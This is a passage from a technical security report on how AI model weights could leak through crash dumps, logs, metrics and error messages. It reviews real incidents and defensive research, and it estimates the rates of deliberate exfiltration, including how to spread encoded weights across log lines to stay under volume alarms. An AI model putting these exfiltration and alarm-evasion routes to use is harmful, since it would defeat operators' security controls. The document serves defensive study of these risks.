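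Readings taken directly from the hardware are much harder to exploit, because the attacker can't just write a false number. Malicious code could run a GPU hard or leave it idle to signal one bit through each power reading. With 8,000 GPUs and a reading every 15 seconds, this would carry about 5.8 MB a day, so leaking a 1 TB model would take 475 years. Health metrics are therefore too slow to leak the weights this way, but a single GPU could leak a 256-bit decryption key for them in just over an hour.

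### How many log lines a model would fill

Ordinary logs are a much faster route for a deliberate leak. The attacker's code reads the weights from memory, encodes them as printable characters and writes them as log lines. A common encoding called base64 turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so a line of 1,000 characters carries 750 bytes of the model. For a 1 TB model, the attacker needs

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 1.33 billion lines.

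A group of servers that writes 100,000 such lines a second would finish in about 13,300 seconds, or 3.7 hours.

That rate amounts to 100 MB of text a second, and published figures from AI companies are far higher. OpenAI processed more than 9 petabytes of logs a day in November 2025, or about 104 GB a second, roughly a thousand times the rate in the example. This figure comes from *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from CNCF, the foundation that maintains much of the software involved. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, produced more than 450 petabytes a month, or roughly 170 GB a second, according to ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025).

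In June 2025, ClickHouse (2025) described OpenAI's log volume as petabytes a day, growing by more than 20 percent a month. ClickHouse sells the database that stores these logs, so it has a reason to advertise large numbers, but the CNCF study gives a similar figure, taken from a talk by an OpenAI engineer.

The 1,000-character log lines in the calculation might look unusual, because typical lines are shorter. Crispin and McDiarmid (2025), in *Scaling our Observability platform beyond 100 Petabytes*, report that ClickHouse's own system held 100 petabytes of logs in 500 trillion rows, an average of 200 bytes a row. The attacker could instead split roughly the same amount of text into more, shorter lines.

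The encoded model is 1.33 TB of text, about as much as OpenAI logs in 13 seconds. A thief could spread it over 30 days by writing 44 GB a day, about one part in 200,000 of the daily log volume. An alarm on the company's total log volume would not detect this.

An alarm on each server might detect the theft better than one on OpenAI's total log volume. That total includes logs from research and every product, but only some of the machines producing them hold the weights of its best model. To finish in 30 days, the thief has to write about 514 log lines a second. If one copy of the model wrote them all, its logs could look unusual. If the lines were spread over 1,000 copies, each would write about one every two seconds, which would be hard to distinguish from normal logging by volume alone.

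The thief also has to retrieve the log lines. OpenAI's logging system keeps only a sample of log lines, according to CNCF's account, so the thief would need to send extra copies or use an error-correcting code, which would slow the theft but not prevent it. The system also offers searches in SQL, a standard database language, which would make it easy for an insider with access to collect the lines. At the time of the study, some of OpenAI's workloads were sending their logs to two different stores, which gives a thief two places to look. Limiting the size and format of log entries would hinder the theft much more than sampling does.

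The sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated in January 2026 would cut the job further, to 83 million lines, or 14 minutes at 100,000 lines a second. They measured it against weights stored in 16 bits each, so a thief would gain less from compressing weights that a company already stores in fewer bits. They also achieved it on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. When they compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to about 1.5 bits per weight, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though they gave it much less repair training than the smaller model. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they tested only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. This uncertainty hardly matters for logs, because even an uncompressed model takes only hours.

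Logs are also a much faster route than the API in Brown and colleagues' example, where a thief controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides stolen data in the model's text answers, using a tenth of the output. Their assumptions allow about 600 MB a day, so a 3.6 TB model, their estimate for GPT-4, would take more than 16 years uncompressed, or about six months with 32-fold compression. The same model would take 13 hours to leave through logs at 100,000 lines a second, so an operator who limits API traffic but not logs leaves the faster route open.

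### Which tools are dangerous, and when

| Tool | Leak with default settings | Leak after a configuration mistake | Use in a deliberate leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python traceback | None, unless the error message includes a tensor | Tensor fragments, if someone turns on local variables | Any text the attacker adds |
| Error reports with local variables | Tensor fragments; possibly a decryption key | Up to 1 MiB per report with Sentry | Many reports, each with different weights |
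| vLLM engine dump | Tensor shapes and settings | Lists of values, if code creates them | Any text the attacker adds |
| Tensor-saving tools | None, because they are off | Whole tensors | A ready-made copying tool |
| SGLang crash-dump folder | None, because it is off | Possibly all of a GPU's memory | Full GPU dumps |
| Profilers | Model design and memory addresses | Temporary copies of GPU memory with Nsight Compute | Extra data in the profile files |
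| Metrics | Operating data | Statistics about tensors | About 46 GB a day in the example above |
| Ordinary logs | Operating data | Whole tensors, if someone prints them in full | 1 TB in hours |

With default settings, none of these tools is likely to leak a useful share of the weights. Error reporters that include local variables by default can still leak the decryption key, but an operator can prevent this by changing one setting. Tensor-saving tools and SGLang's crash-dump folder put the weights at risk when someone turns them on in production without checking what they save and where the files go.

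Ordinary logs and metrics are dangerous mainly when an attacker uses them. They are the hardest to deal with because an operator can switch off the debugging tools but can't run a service without any logs or metrics.

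## Incidents in which dumps and logs exposed secrets

Dumps and logs have exposed cryptographic keys, login tokens and private messages at several companies. None of the incidents described here is known to have exposed secret model weights, but AI companies use the same kinds of tools, and one of the leaks contained hundreds of gigabytes of data. The best-known case is the theft of a Microsoft signing key, although the evidence that a dump exposed the key is weaker than the evidence in the other cases.

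### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US government and industry experts. The Board links the group to the Chinese government and reports that the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

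The group got in with forged login tokens. When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft's servers issue a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and sign it with a secret key. The mail servers accept the token because of its signature. Storm-0558 had a copy of a signing key from 2016, so it could make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

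The State Department's security staff, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. In mid-June they saw an alert from a rule they had written to catch unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised people's devices, and took another ten days to find the forged tokens.

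Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the attackers had obtained the key. One was that an insider had stolen it during its creation, and another was that the attackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. A team for each hypothesis tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it.

In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) presented one explanation as the most probable:

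1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's software normally removes sensitive information from such dumps. A race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) left the key in this one.
3. Microsoft's systems failed to detect the key in the dump.
4. Microsoft moved the dump from its isolated production network to a debugging environment on its corporate network, which had an internet connection.
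5. Microsoft's scans for stray credentials also missed the key.
6. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs showing the group copying the file, because it had not kept logs from that far back.

### Microsoft's correction

In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction that changed most of the steps in this account.

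| Subject | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The dump | A dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| The race condition | It let the key into the dump | It affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it |
| Moving dumps to the debugging environment | This followed Microsoft's standard process | Microsoft did not prohibit it then, so it could have happened; Microsoft prohibits it now |
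| Scans for credentials | They missed the key, and Microsoft had fixed the problem | The scanning technology has limitations, which Microsoft will address as it finds them |
| How the group got the key | Most probably from the crash dump | The leading hypothesis is that operational errors let key material out, and that the group reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account |

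In the first version, the race condition explained how the key had survived the software that removes secrets from dumps. The correction removes that explanation and doesn't replace it, so even if the dump did leave the secure environment, it's unclear why it would have contained the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that the key was ever in a crash dump or left Microsoft in one. It concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key. According to the Board, Microsoft came to consider the dump theory no more probable than the others. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's public statement that it still had a leading hypothesis. Both can be true only if "key material" in that statement means something other than a dump, which the wording allows.

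Soon after publishing its first account, Microsoft realised that parts of it were wrong. It acknowledged this to the Board in November 2023 and published the correction four months later, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft told the Board it considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

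Microsoft also inferred the connection to the engineer's account. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group first compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the group used the device to capture a login token and impersonate the engineer. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the key theft, but suspects it did because it knows of no other time when the group entered its network.

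The case therefore doesn't establish that a crash dump leaked the key. But the company had allowed staff to move crash dumps out of its highly restricted production network, and its scanning tools had weaknesses it hadn't known about.

Model weights could leak by the suspected route, because moving a dump to a debugging network copies the whole file, whatever its size. An AI company that sent full GPU dumps to its engineers this way would be moving the weights to a less protected network. A thief would still have to get hundreds of gigabytes out of that network, which is much harder to hide than copying out a key.

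Replacing the key on time would have limited the damage. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, a month before the crash, but postponed doing so. It later stopped replacing consumer keys after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. The Board notes that if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, this one would not have been valid in 2023. An AI company cannot invalidate the weights in an old dump the way Microsoft could have invalidated the key.

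### Memory dumps that anyone could download

The Israeli company TeleMessage made versions of messaging apps that archive users' conversations. Its customers included banks and government agencies, and Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, was photographed using its version of Signal. In May 2025, a hacker told the journalist Micah Lee how to get memory dumps from TeleMessage's archive server.

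TeleMessage's server ran Spring Boot, a framework for Java programs, with Actuator, an add-on for monitoring running programs. One of Actuator's pages produces a heap dump, a copy of the memory where a Java program keeps its working data. Anyone could open this page on the server without a password and receive a dump of about 150 MB. The hacker found the page with a tool that searches websites for publicly available pages. The whole process took 15 to 20 minutes, Lee reported in *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (2025). The program didn't have to crash, and the hacker didn't have to run any code on the server.

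On 4 May 2025, a hacker loaded the page repeatedly and saved each dump. In *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more*, Lee (2025) analysed the resulting 2,729 dumps (384 GB) and extracted 60,012 messages, of which 36,388 were readable and the rest encrypted. Lee had earlier found private keys in the dumps as well. *CVE-2025-48927 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms that attackers had exploited the open page.

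Each dump contained only what the server was handling at that moment, so Lee often found one message from a group chat without the rest of the conversation. The hacker got more data by collecting repeated dumps, because the contents of memory kept changing. Model weights stay the same between requests, so a thief would need only one complete copy.

TeleMessage's page would not have exposed weights in GPU memory, because a Java heap dump doesn't include that memory. But the hacker took 384 GB in one day, and at that rate a 1 TB model would take less than three days to copy. The one-day total was about 38 times what RAND's example cap would allow out in a year for a model of that size. The files were 130 to 291 MB each, so an alarm triggered only by very large files would have missed them.

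Other organisations had made the same mistake. In July 2025, after the US government warned of attacks on TeleMessage, the security company GreyNoise looked for other systems with the flaw. Its report, *Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927* (2025), says that many devices were still vulnerable. GreyNoise traces the problem to the Spring Boot Actuator add-on, whereas the government database attributes it to how TeleMessage had configured the add-on. In either case, operators can prevent it by switching the page off or restricting access to it.

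### How a small dump can lead to terabytes

A heap dump also exposed data from Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary. Flüpke and Kreil's *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a talk at a German hacker congress in December 2024, showed how they had reached the data. According to their slides, they listed Volkswagen's web addresses, guessed page names and then requested a heap dump from an Actuator page. Nebelwelt's *38c3*, a report on the congress, notes that the heap-dump feature had been left enabled.

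The dump contained keys to storage that Cariad rented from Amazon, according to the technology news site Techzine. The storage held movement data for about 800,000 electric cars, including locations accurate to within 10 centimetres for 460,000 of them. The researchers also obtained credentials for Volkswagen's identity service, which gave access to more than 600,000 pieces of customer data, according to the German technology publication Heise. The Chaos Computer Club, the hacker association that organises the congress, notified Cariad, which says it responded within a day.

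The exposed event data came to 9.5 TB, compared with 1 TB for the model in the earlier examples, yet the dump needed to contain only the keys. This makes Cariad the closest parallel to a leak of model weights. A serving program that downloads its weights from cloud storage needs credentials for that storage, and these may still be in host memory when someone takes a dump. A thief who found them could download the whole model, even if the dump left out GPU memory.

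A cap on the data leaving the serving machines would not stop this download, because the weights would come directly from storage. The operator can prevent it by configuring the storage to accept requests only from the operator's network, or by giving each server credentials that expire quickly. Encrypting the stored weights also helps, provided the decryption key isn't in the same dump.

### Secrets printed in public logs

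In March 2025, attackers used logs to steal secrets. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, can automatically build and test a project when someone changes it. Projects often use other people's scripts, called actions, for common steps. One popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that have changed.

A project usually requests an action by its version tag, a label that points to a particular copy of the code. The attackers moved many of the action's tags, including one for its first version, to point to malicious code, so projects that had not changed anything started running it. According to the GitHub advisory published by GCVE, a vulnerability database, the malicious script searched the memory of the program that runs each job and printed the secrets it found in the job's log. Many open-source projects make these logs public.

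*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, private cryptographic keys and tokens for publishing software among the exposed secrets. CISA suggests that the attackers may have got in through another compromised action, reviewdog/action-setup. The malicious code was active on 14 and 15 March, and the developers have since released a corrected version.

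The attackers could get the secrets from GitHub's logs, so they didn't need to send anything to a server of their own. A firewall that blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses would not have prevented this. Projects could have protected themselves by specifying an exact commit of the action's code instead of a tag, which can be moved to different code.

This incident is good evidence that attackers will use logs to get data out, but in this case they took only small secrets that way. Machines that build and test software don't usually hold a company's best model. On a serving machine, similar code could print any memory it could read, including any weights in host memory. If the weights were only on the GPU, the attackers would need extra code to copy them off it first.

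The system might not accept 1 TB of text in one job's log, and if it did, a model of that size would be impossible to miss. A large group of servers could write out the model in 3.7 hours at the log rate in the earlier example, well within the two days that the malicious action was active.

### DeepSeek's open log database

A log can also leak after a company has collected it. In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz examined about 30 public web addresses belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Most led to ordinary pages, such as the chatbot and developer documentation. Wiz then checked less common ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Within minutes of starting, it had found two that led to a ClickHouse database that required no password.

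One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest dated 6 January. They included users' conversations with the chatbot, API keys, the names of internal services and the layout of folders on DeepSeek's servers. A visitor could run any database command from a web browser, and so could have altered or deleted records as well as read them. Wiz only listed what was there and reported the problem to DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

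The table Wiz found was far too small to hold a large model. A million entries of 1,000 characters each would hold 750 MB of encoded weights, less than a thousandth of a 1 TB model. ClickHouse can store far more, and some other companies use it to hold many petabytes of logs. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of R1, its best-known model at the time, so a thief had no need to steal them.

Wiz warned that the database might also have let an intruder read files from the server's disk with a database command, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it. Wiz didn't test this. A log server has little reason to store model weights, but if it could reach a shared disk containing them, a thief could copy the weights file directly.

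An open log database would also let an attacker who had already planted malicious code on a serving machine, written to copy weights into the logs, collect those log lines from anywhere without an employee's account.

### Crash reports read in transit

The oldest case concerns the reports that Windows can send to Microsoft when a program or the whole computer crashes. In 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel described leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was intercepting these reports. *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the passage at length.

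An NSA hacking unit could enter a target computer's identifier, such as its internet address, into a database. The agency's XKeyscore surveillance system then picked that computer's crash reports out of internet traffic and alerted analysts. Windows sent these reports unencrypted at the time, according to Threatpost's *Unencrypted Windows Error Crash Reports a Treasure for NSA, Hackers Alike*. The reports contained details of the computer and its programs that could help the agency break in.

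It's unclear how much the NSA gained from this. Der Spiegel judged that the method had little practical importance against individual targets. Schneier, a security researcher, suggested that a large collection of reports might be more valuable because it could reveal flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed. A former Microsoft employee agreed in a comment on the post and added that Windows had encrypted the reports since version 8 or 10.

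The published documents don't show the NSA recovering large amounts of memory from crash reports, so they are not evidence that a model could leak this way. In principle, though, someone tapping a network link could copy an unencrypted file of any size, including a GPU dump streamed to another machine or sent to a chip maker for analysis. Encryption protects the file in transit, but the recipient can still read it, so an attacker may try to break into the recipient's systems instead.

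Small error reports from an AI server can also help an attacker prepare a theft, because they may identify the server's software versions, its GPUs and the faults that make it crash.

### Leaks that nobody notices

These cases don't show how often dumps and logs leak secrets. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many companies use the tools, how many expose the output and how often someone copies it. GreyNoise found that many devices had open heap-dump pages, which is only part of that information. An open page makes theft possible, but its owner may have no record of who has used it.

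Leaks that outsiders can see, such as pages open to the internet, are also more likely to become public than leaks they can't see, such as an employee copying a GPU dump from an internal folder. A customer detected the Microsoft intrusion, and hackers or security researchers found the open systems at TeleMessage, Cariad and DeepSeek. The NSA's interception became public through leaked documents. In the published accounts of these five cases, the company responsible for the data was never the first to discover the problem.

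A thief can also use stolen weights without alerting the victim, by running the model on private machines and never contacting the company that trained it. Storm-0558 had to use its stolen key on Microsoft's own servers, where it left traces. After Microsoft cancelled the key, any new attempt to use it was recognisable as an attack, which helped investigators follow the group.

Even when a company discovers a theft, it may be too late to find the cause. Microsoft's investigation was still open nine months after the discovery, and the logs that might have shown the cause were gone. The email intrusion may also have begun before the published start date of 15 May 2023, because standard logs went back only 30 days. An AI company that discovered a leak of its weights after two years would face the same difficulty unless it had kept records of who opened or copied each dump.

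## Experiments on removing secrets from dumps and on extracting them through errors

Secrets end up in dumps and logs, but the known incidents don't show how well a company can keep them out. Experiments can measure this, because the researchers plant the secret themselves and know what to look for afterwards. No such experiment on model weights appears to have been published. The existing studies follow passwords, cookies and other personal data through ordinary programs, so only some of their results apply to weights.

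A company can remove secrets from a dump in two main ways. Content scanning searches the data for known patterns, such as the format of an email address, and deletes any matches. With exclusion by location, a programmer marks the region of memory that holds the secret, and the dump leaves that region out regardless of what the data looks like. Linux offers this through a setting called `MADV_DONTDUMP`.

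### Searching for secrets by their content

Satvat and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing Privacy*, examined about 2.5 million leaked crash reports from a web browser, spanning six years. They found more than 20,000 session and token IDs, which websites use to recognise a logged-in user, along with 9,000 email addresses and 600 passwords, or roughly one password for every 4,000 reports. The true numbers may be higher, because a search can miss secrets in formats it doesn't cover.

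Satvat and colleagues suggested automatically replacing sensitive data that matches a pattern. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2020) object in *Desensitization* that pattern searches work for general formats, such as web addresses, but not for data that only one program uses. Microsoft's scans for stray credentials also had weaknesses, even though credentials are among the easier secrets to recognise.

*Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2004) showed how easily a search can miss even a known secret. The researchers built TaintBochs, which simulates a complete PC running ordinary operating systems and programs. When a secret such as a typed password enters the machine, TaintBochs flags the bytes of memory that hold it. When an instruction copies a flagged byte or calculates something from it, the simulator flags the result too. The researchers could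 then list the places that held password data, whatever form it took.

A password appeared as keyboard codes, as plain text and as the window system's own codes on its way from the keyboard to the screen. Some programs also stored it as a series of one-character strings. A text search for the password would have missed many of these copies, although nobody had tried to disguise them.

Serving software changes the form of weights in similar ways. It may convert them to another number format, rearrange a matrix to suit the GPU or split it between GPUs. But unlike someone searching for unknown passwords, the operator has a copy of the weights to compare against. It could store an 8-byte fingerprint for every 4 KB block of the loaded model (about 2 GB of fingerprints for a 1 TB model) and search each dump for matching blocks.

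Such a search could find an accidental copy if the operator had fingerprinted the weights in the form the server uses. It would do little against a deliberate leak, because changing one bit in each block would break every match. Weights also have a statistical pattern, as most are close to zero, but compression or encryption hides it. Many keys are easier to find because software stores them with a standard header or prefix.

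### Copies that programs leave behind

Chow and colleagues used TaintBochs to follow passwords through the Mozilla web browser, the Apache web server with a small Perl script, the text editor Emacs, and Windows 2000. In all four cases, copies of the passwords stayed in memory after the software had finished with them. Some were in places the application's programmers didn't control, such as the Linux kernel's network buffers and a queue of keystrokes that Linux uses to generate random numbers. Mozilla made one extra copy just to compare two pieces of text.

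Small changes removed many of the leftovers. When the researchers made Mozilla overwrite each text string before releasing its memory, the password data left in the browser fell by half. In Emacs, two added lines of code erased the leftover strings and keystrokes they targeted. *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) proposed a general version, in which the system clears memory when a program releases it.

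The 2004 paper also describes how such a fix can fail without the programmer noticing. Several compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, deleted the instruction to clear a buffer because the program never read the buffer again. The source code can therefore look correct while the secret is still in memory, so an operator has to check the memory of the running server.

Clearing released memory would help remove the copies of the weights that a model server makes while loading, such as those in the host buffers used to transfer weights to the GPU. It would not affect the main copy, which stays in use.

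TaintBochs itself could not trace weights through a modern server. It didn't track data inside devices, so it would lose track of the weights once they reached a GPU. It also didn't cover the wide registers that CPUs use to process several numbers at once.

A version that did cover GPUs would flag too much. The model calculates every activation and every next-token score from the weights, so the simulator would flag all of these as secret, and probably the answers to customers as well. To make the tool useful, someone would have to decide which calculated results still count as weights.

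### Keeping secrets in a separate region

The most direct test of exclusion by location is a system for programs written in C, which Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003), in *Scrash*, built at the University of California, Berkeley. It works in four steps:

1. The programmer labels the variables that hold secrets, or uses a prepared file that labels everything the program reads from certain sources.
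2. An analysis tool works out which other variables the secrets could reach.
3. Scrash rewrites the program so that all these variables are in a separate region of memory.
4. If the program crashes, a cleaning program finds this region in the core dump and overwrites it.

Broadwell and colleagues tested the result on OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers. They typed a password, crashed the program and searched the dump. The original program's dump contained the password. The rewritten program's dump had it in the separate region, and cleaning the dump removed it.

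With the protection, copying a 100 MB file took only 6 percent longer, compared with 33 percent longer under an earlier design. An artificial program that did almost nothing but call functions slowed by 22 percent. A model server would probably slow down less, because it would need to mark a few large blocks of memory once, at loading, rather than move thousands of small variables.

To avoid missing secrets, the analysis tool marked a lot of harmless data as secret. In short test sessions, 98 percent of OpenSSH's memory requests went to the secret region, compared with 87 percent for a calendar program and 27 percent for a desktop organiser. Broadwell and colleagues argue that the remaining data is more useful for debugging OpenSSH than the data marked secret, but they didn't test whether engineers could still find bugs with it.

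All of OpenSSH's memory requests went through one function, so Scrash couldn't distinguish the requests for secrets and put everything in the secret region until the researchers changed the code. Model servers could have the same problem. PyTorch uses a shared allocator that hands out GPU memory for both weights and activations. The allocator works without distinguishing between them, so the code that loads the model would have to label the weights.

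Scrash cannot rewrite precompiled libraries, which may leave pieces of a secret in ordinary memory. It also leaves the processor's registers in the dump. The cleaning program runs after the system has written the file, so a complete dump exists on disk for a time. Broadwell and colleagues suggest building the cleaning into the operating system to close this gap.

Scrash also depends on the programmer being honest, because a dishonest one could easily send the secret out another way. It therefore protects only against accidental leaks.

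### Keeping only what debugging needs

Ding and colleagues take the opposite approach and list the data to keep. Their tool sets everything to zero except what engineers commonly use to analyse a crash: pointers (stored memory addresses), the program's records of how it has divided up its memory, and traces of several common types of attack. To find the pointers on a 64-bit machine, the tool reads memory eight bytes at a time and checks whether each value is an address the program can use.

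The researchers collected 13,390 crash reports from five programs, including the Firefox browser and the video-processing program ffmpeg. On average, the tool removed 80.9 percent of the non-zero bytes from full core dumps and 49.0 percent from minidumps, which are smaller reports that already leave out most of the program's data. The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 86.6 and 40.9 percent, with no explanation.

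Two services that sort crash reports, one of them Firefox's own, put each report in the same group before and after cleaning. Engineers could still see which crashes came from the same bug. Finding the cause of a difficult bug may take more information than a cleaned dump contains, so Ding and colleagues suggest that some volunteers send complete dumps. If an AI company did the same, a few of its servers would produce complete dumps, and those could be enough to leak the whole model.

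How much the tool removed depended on what was in memory. It removed only 59 percent of the contents of dumps from PHP, a programming-language interpreter whose memory is full of pointers. It removed 93.5 percent from ffmpeg dumps, because much of the memory held video and audio files. A model server's memory is closer to ffmpeg's, since it is mostly large arrays of numbers.

A few weights would still get through because eight bytes of them happened to form a valid address. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB, their bytes look random, and the program can use 1 TB of addresses. A 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so the chance that one group of eight bytes passes the test is about one in 18 million. The model has 125 billion such groups, and the tool would keep about

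125 billion ÷ 18.4 million ≈ 6,800 groups,

or 54 KB. Real weights are not random, so the actual amount would differ, but a leak of this size is harmless.

The tool would not stop a deliberate leak, because an attacker could store the weights as numbers that look like valid addresses. One of the test programs came from a hacking competition, where some attackers filled its memory with pointers for a different reason. In the worst case, the cleaned file was still 67 percent of its original size.

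### Copies that escape the marked region

Excluding data from a dump by its memory location is better suited to weights than to passwords, because weights stay in a few large blocks whose addresses the server tracks. Marking those blocks for exclusion would keep the main copy out of the dump, whatever its number format. But a server makes other copies, and each one needs its own protection.

| Copy of the weights | What would keep it out |
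|---|---|
| Host buffers used during loading | Marking the buffers as well, then overwriting them |
| Parts of the weights file that Linux keeps in its page cache | A kernel-dump filter that leaves out the cache |
| Unpacked weights that a GPU function stores temporarily | Leaving out all of the GPU's main memory |
| Small blocks in a GPU's shared memory | NVIDIA's separate flag for shared memory |
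| Values in GPU registers | Logging the error without writing a dump |
| Values in an error trace | Turning off the collection of local variables |

Host buffers and the page cache matter most, because the other leftovers are much smaller.

Memory can also still contain secrets when it is reused for another purpose. When Scrash's secret region shrinks, the memory it gives up is no longer marked as secret, so Broadwell and colleagues made Scrash overwrite that memory first. A recent bug in vLLM shows what can happen when software skips this step. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026), a GPU function that unpacks compressed weights reserved memory for its full output but could fill only part of it. The rest still contained earlier data, possibly from other customers' requests.

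The vLLM advisory doesn't mention leaked weights, and it rates the flaw as medium. But the same thing could happen with memory that had held a model's weights, for example after a server switched models. A dump tool that excluded the weights by address would then treat the leftover values as ordinary data. The operator can prevent this by clearing GPU memory before reusing it, though this slows the server somewhat.

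### The missing test on a multi-GPU server

The studies of Scrash, TaintBochs and crash-report cleaning all used CPU programs, and the newest appeared in 2020. None covers a language model split across several GPUs. The closest test is Kaichao You's check of an NVIDIA dump flag, which used one small tensor.

Researchers could run an openly published model on eight or sixteen GPUs with every recommended protection turned on, then cause different types of failure. These should include an illegal memory access, a crash during loading, a GPU hang and running out of memory, because each can leave copies of the weights in different places. The researchers would then collect every file and message the servers produced and search them for the weights in each number format the software uses. Because they know all the weights, they could report how many bytes leaked.

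They would also have to measure how much the protection hinders debugging. Ding and colleagues tested how well crashes are sorted into the right groups, which is only part of an engineer's work. A better measure would be to plant known bugs and compare how many of them engineers find with cleaned dumps and with full ones. The planted bugs should include some that produce wrong numbers instead of a crash.

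Speed could be another obstacle. Ding and colleagues' tool typically took about 10 seconds to clean dumps of a gigabyte or more, so at the same rate an 80 GB GPU dump would take around ten minutes. A faster version should be possible, because they wrote the tool in Python and limited it to four processor cores. Leaving GPU memory out of the dump avoids the problem, because very little is left to clean.

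### An error message that named a memory region

Other researchers have tested serving software as an attacker would, by causing errors and examining what the server reveals. In the cases they found in Triton and vLLM, the server sent the information to whoever had made the request, in an error message returned instead of the model's answer. Allowing only API traffic out of the building would not have stopped the leak, because the information left through the API.

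Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source program for running models built with different AI libraries. Its component for Python models uses two processes that exchange data through a region of shared memory. Each region has a long, partly random name that outsiders are not supposed to know. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a type of request that caused an error message containing the region's full name.

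The 69-character name contains no weights, but it was dangerous because Triton also lets customers pass data to the server through their own shared memory. Triton didn't check that the region a customer named belonged to that customer, so someone who knew the internal name could read and change the server's private data. Wiz concluded that this could lead to complete control of the server, and lists theft of proprietary models first among the possible consequences.

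Wiz did not publish the last part of the attack or report taking any weights, so the theft is plausible but has not been demonstrated. However, anyone who controls a serving program can run code where the weights are loaded, which is the access a deliberate leak requires.

The same error message came up at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) states that an attacker could combine the leak with other flaws to run code. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), listed no known attacks when NVIDIA published it in August 2025.

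Wiz reported the problem on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07, released on 4 August. Removing the name from the error message makes an attack harder, but the missing check was the more serious fault. A server that relies on a secret name is at risk from any log, trace or dump that contains that name.

### A memory address that vLLM revealed twice

The vLLM case involves even less data. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses, a protection called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). Many attacks on memory work only if the attacker knows the address of something, and a wrong guess usually just crashes the program.

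According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), vLLM returned an error message containing a memory address when it received an invalid image. The address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. Combined with a separate flaw in image-decoding software, this leak could let the attacker run code on the server. The leak affected versions from 0.8.3 until the developers fixed it in 0.14.1.

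Narrowing 4 billion possibilities to 8 takes only about 29 bits, less than four bytes. No limit on the volume of outgoing data could be low enough to stop a leak that small, but a limit would still apply when the attacker later tried to send out the weights.

vLLM's developers dealt with the message by adding a filter that removes memory addresses from error text. This is a form of content scanning, and it soon proved incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an advisory based on work by the researcher Kai Aizen, gives the dates:

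- On 9 January 2026, the developers added the filter to four places that handle errors.
- On 15 January, they added support for requests in the format of Anthropic's API, without the filter.
- On 2 March, they repeated the omission in a feature that counts tokens.
- On 12 May, they reorganised the speech-recognition code, which also sent out unfiltered errors.
- On 26 May, five lines of code could still reveal an address.

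vLLM did have a general error handler that applied the filter, but the new code caught its own errors and replied before the handler could act. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) dates the second advisory to 17 June. The correction came in version 0.23.1rc0, according to Intruder, a company that tracks software flaws.

The pattern also recognised an address only in the exact form that Python normally prints, so it would have missed one that a library printed in capital letters. Aizen recommends a broader pattern and a single filter for all outgoing errors. The single filter would cover new code by default, without developers having to remember to protect each feature.

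The filter also protected only the replies to customers. In the code that OSV quotes, vLLM writes the original error message to the server's log before replying, so an intruder who can read the logs could find the address there even after the fix. The address stops being useful when the program restarts, because the operating system then chooses new locations, so old logs are a much smaller risk than recent ones.

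### Memory that left inside a model file

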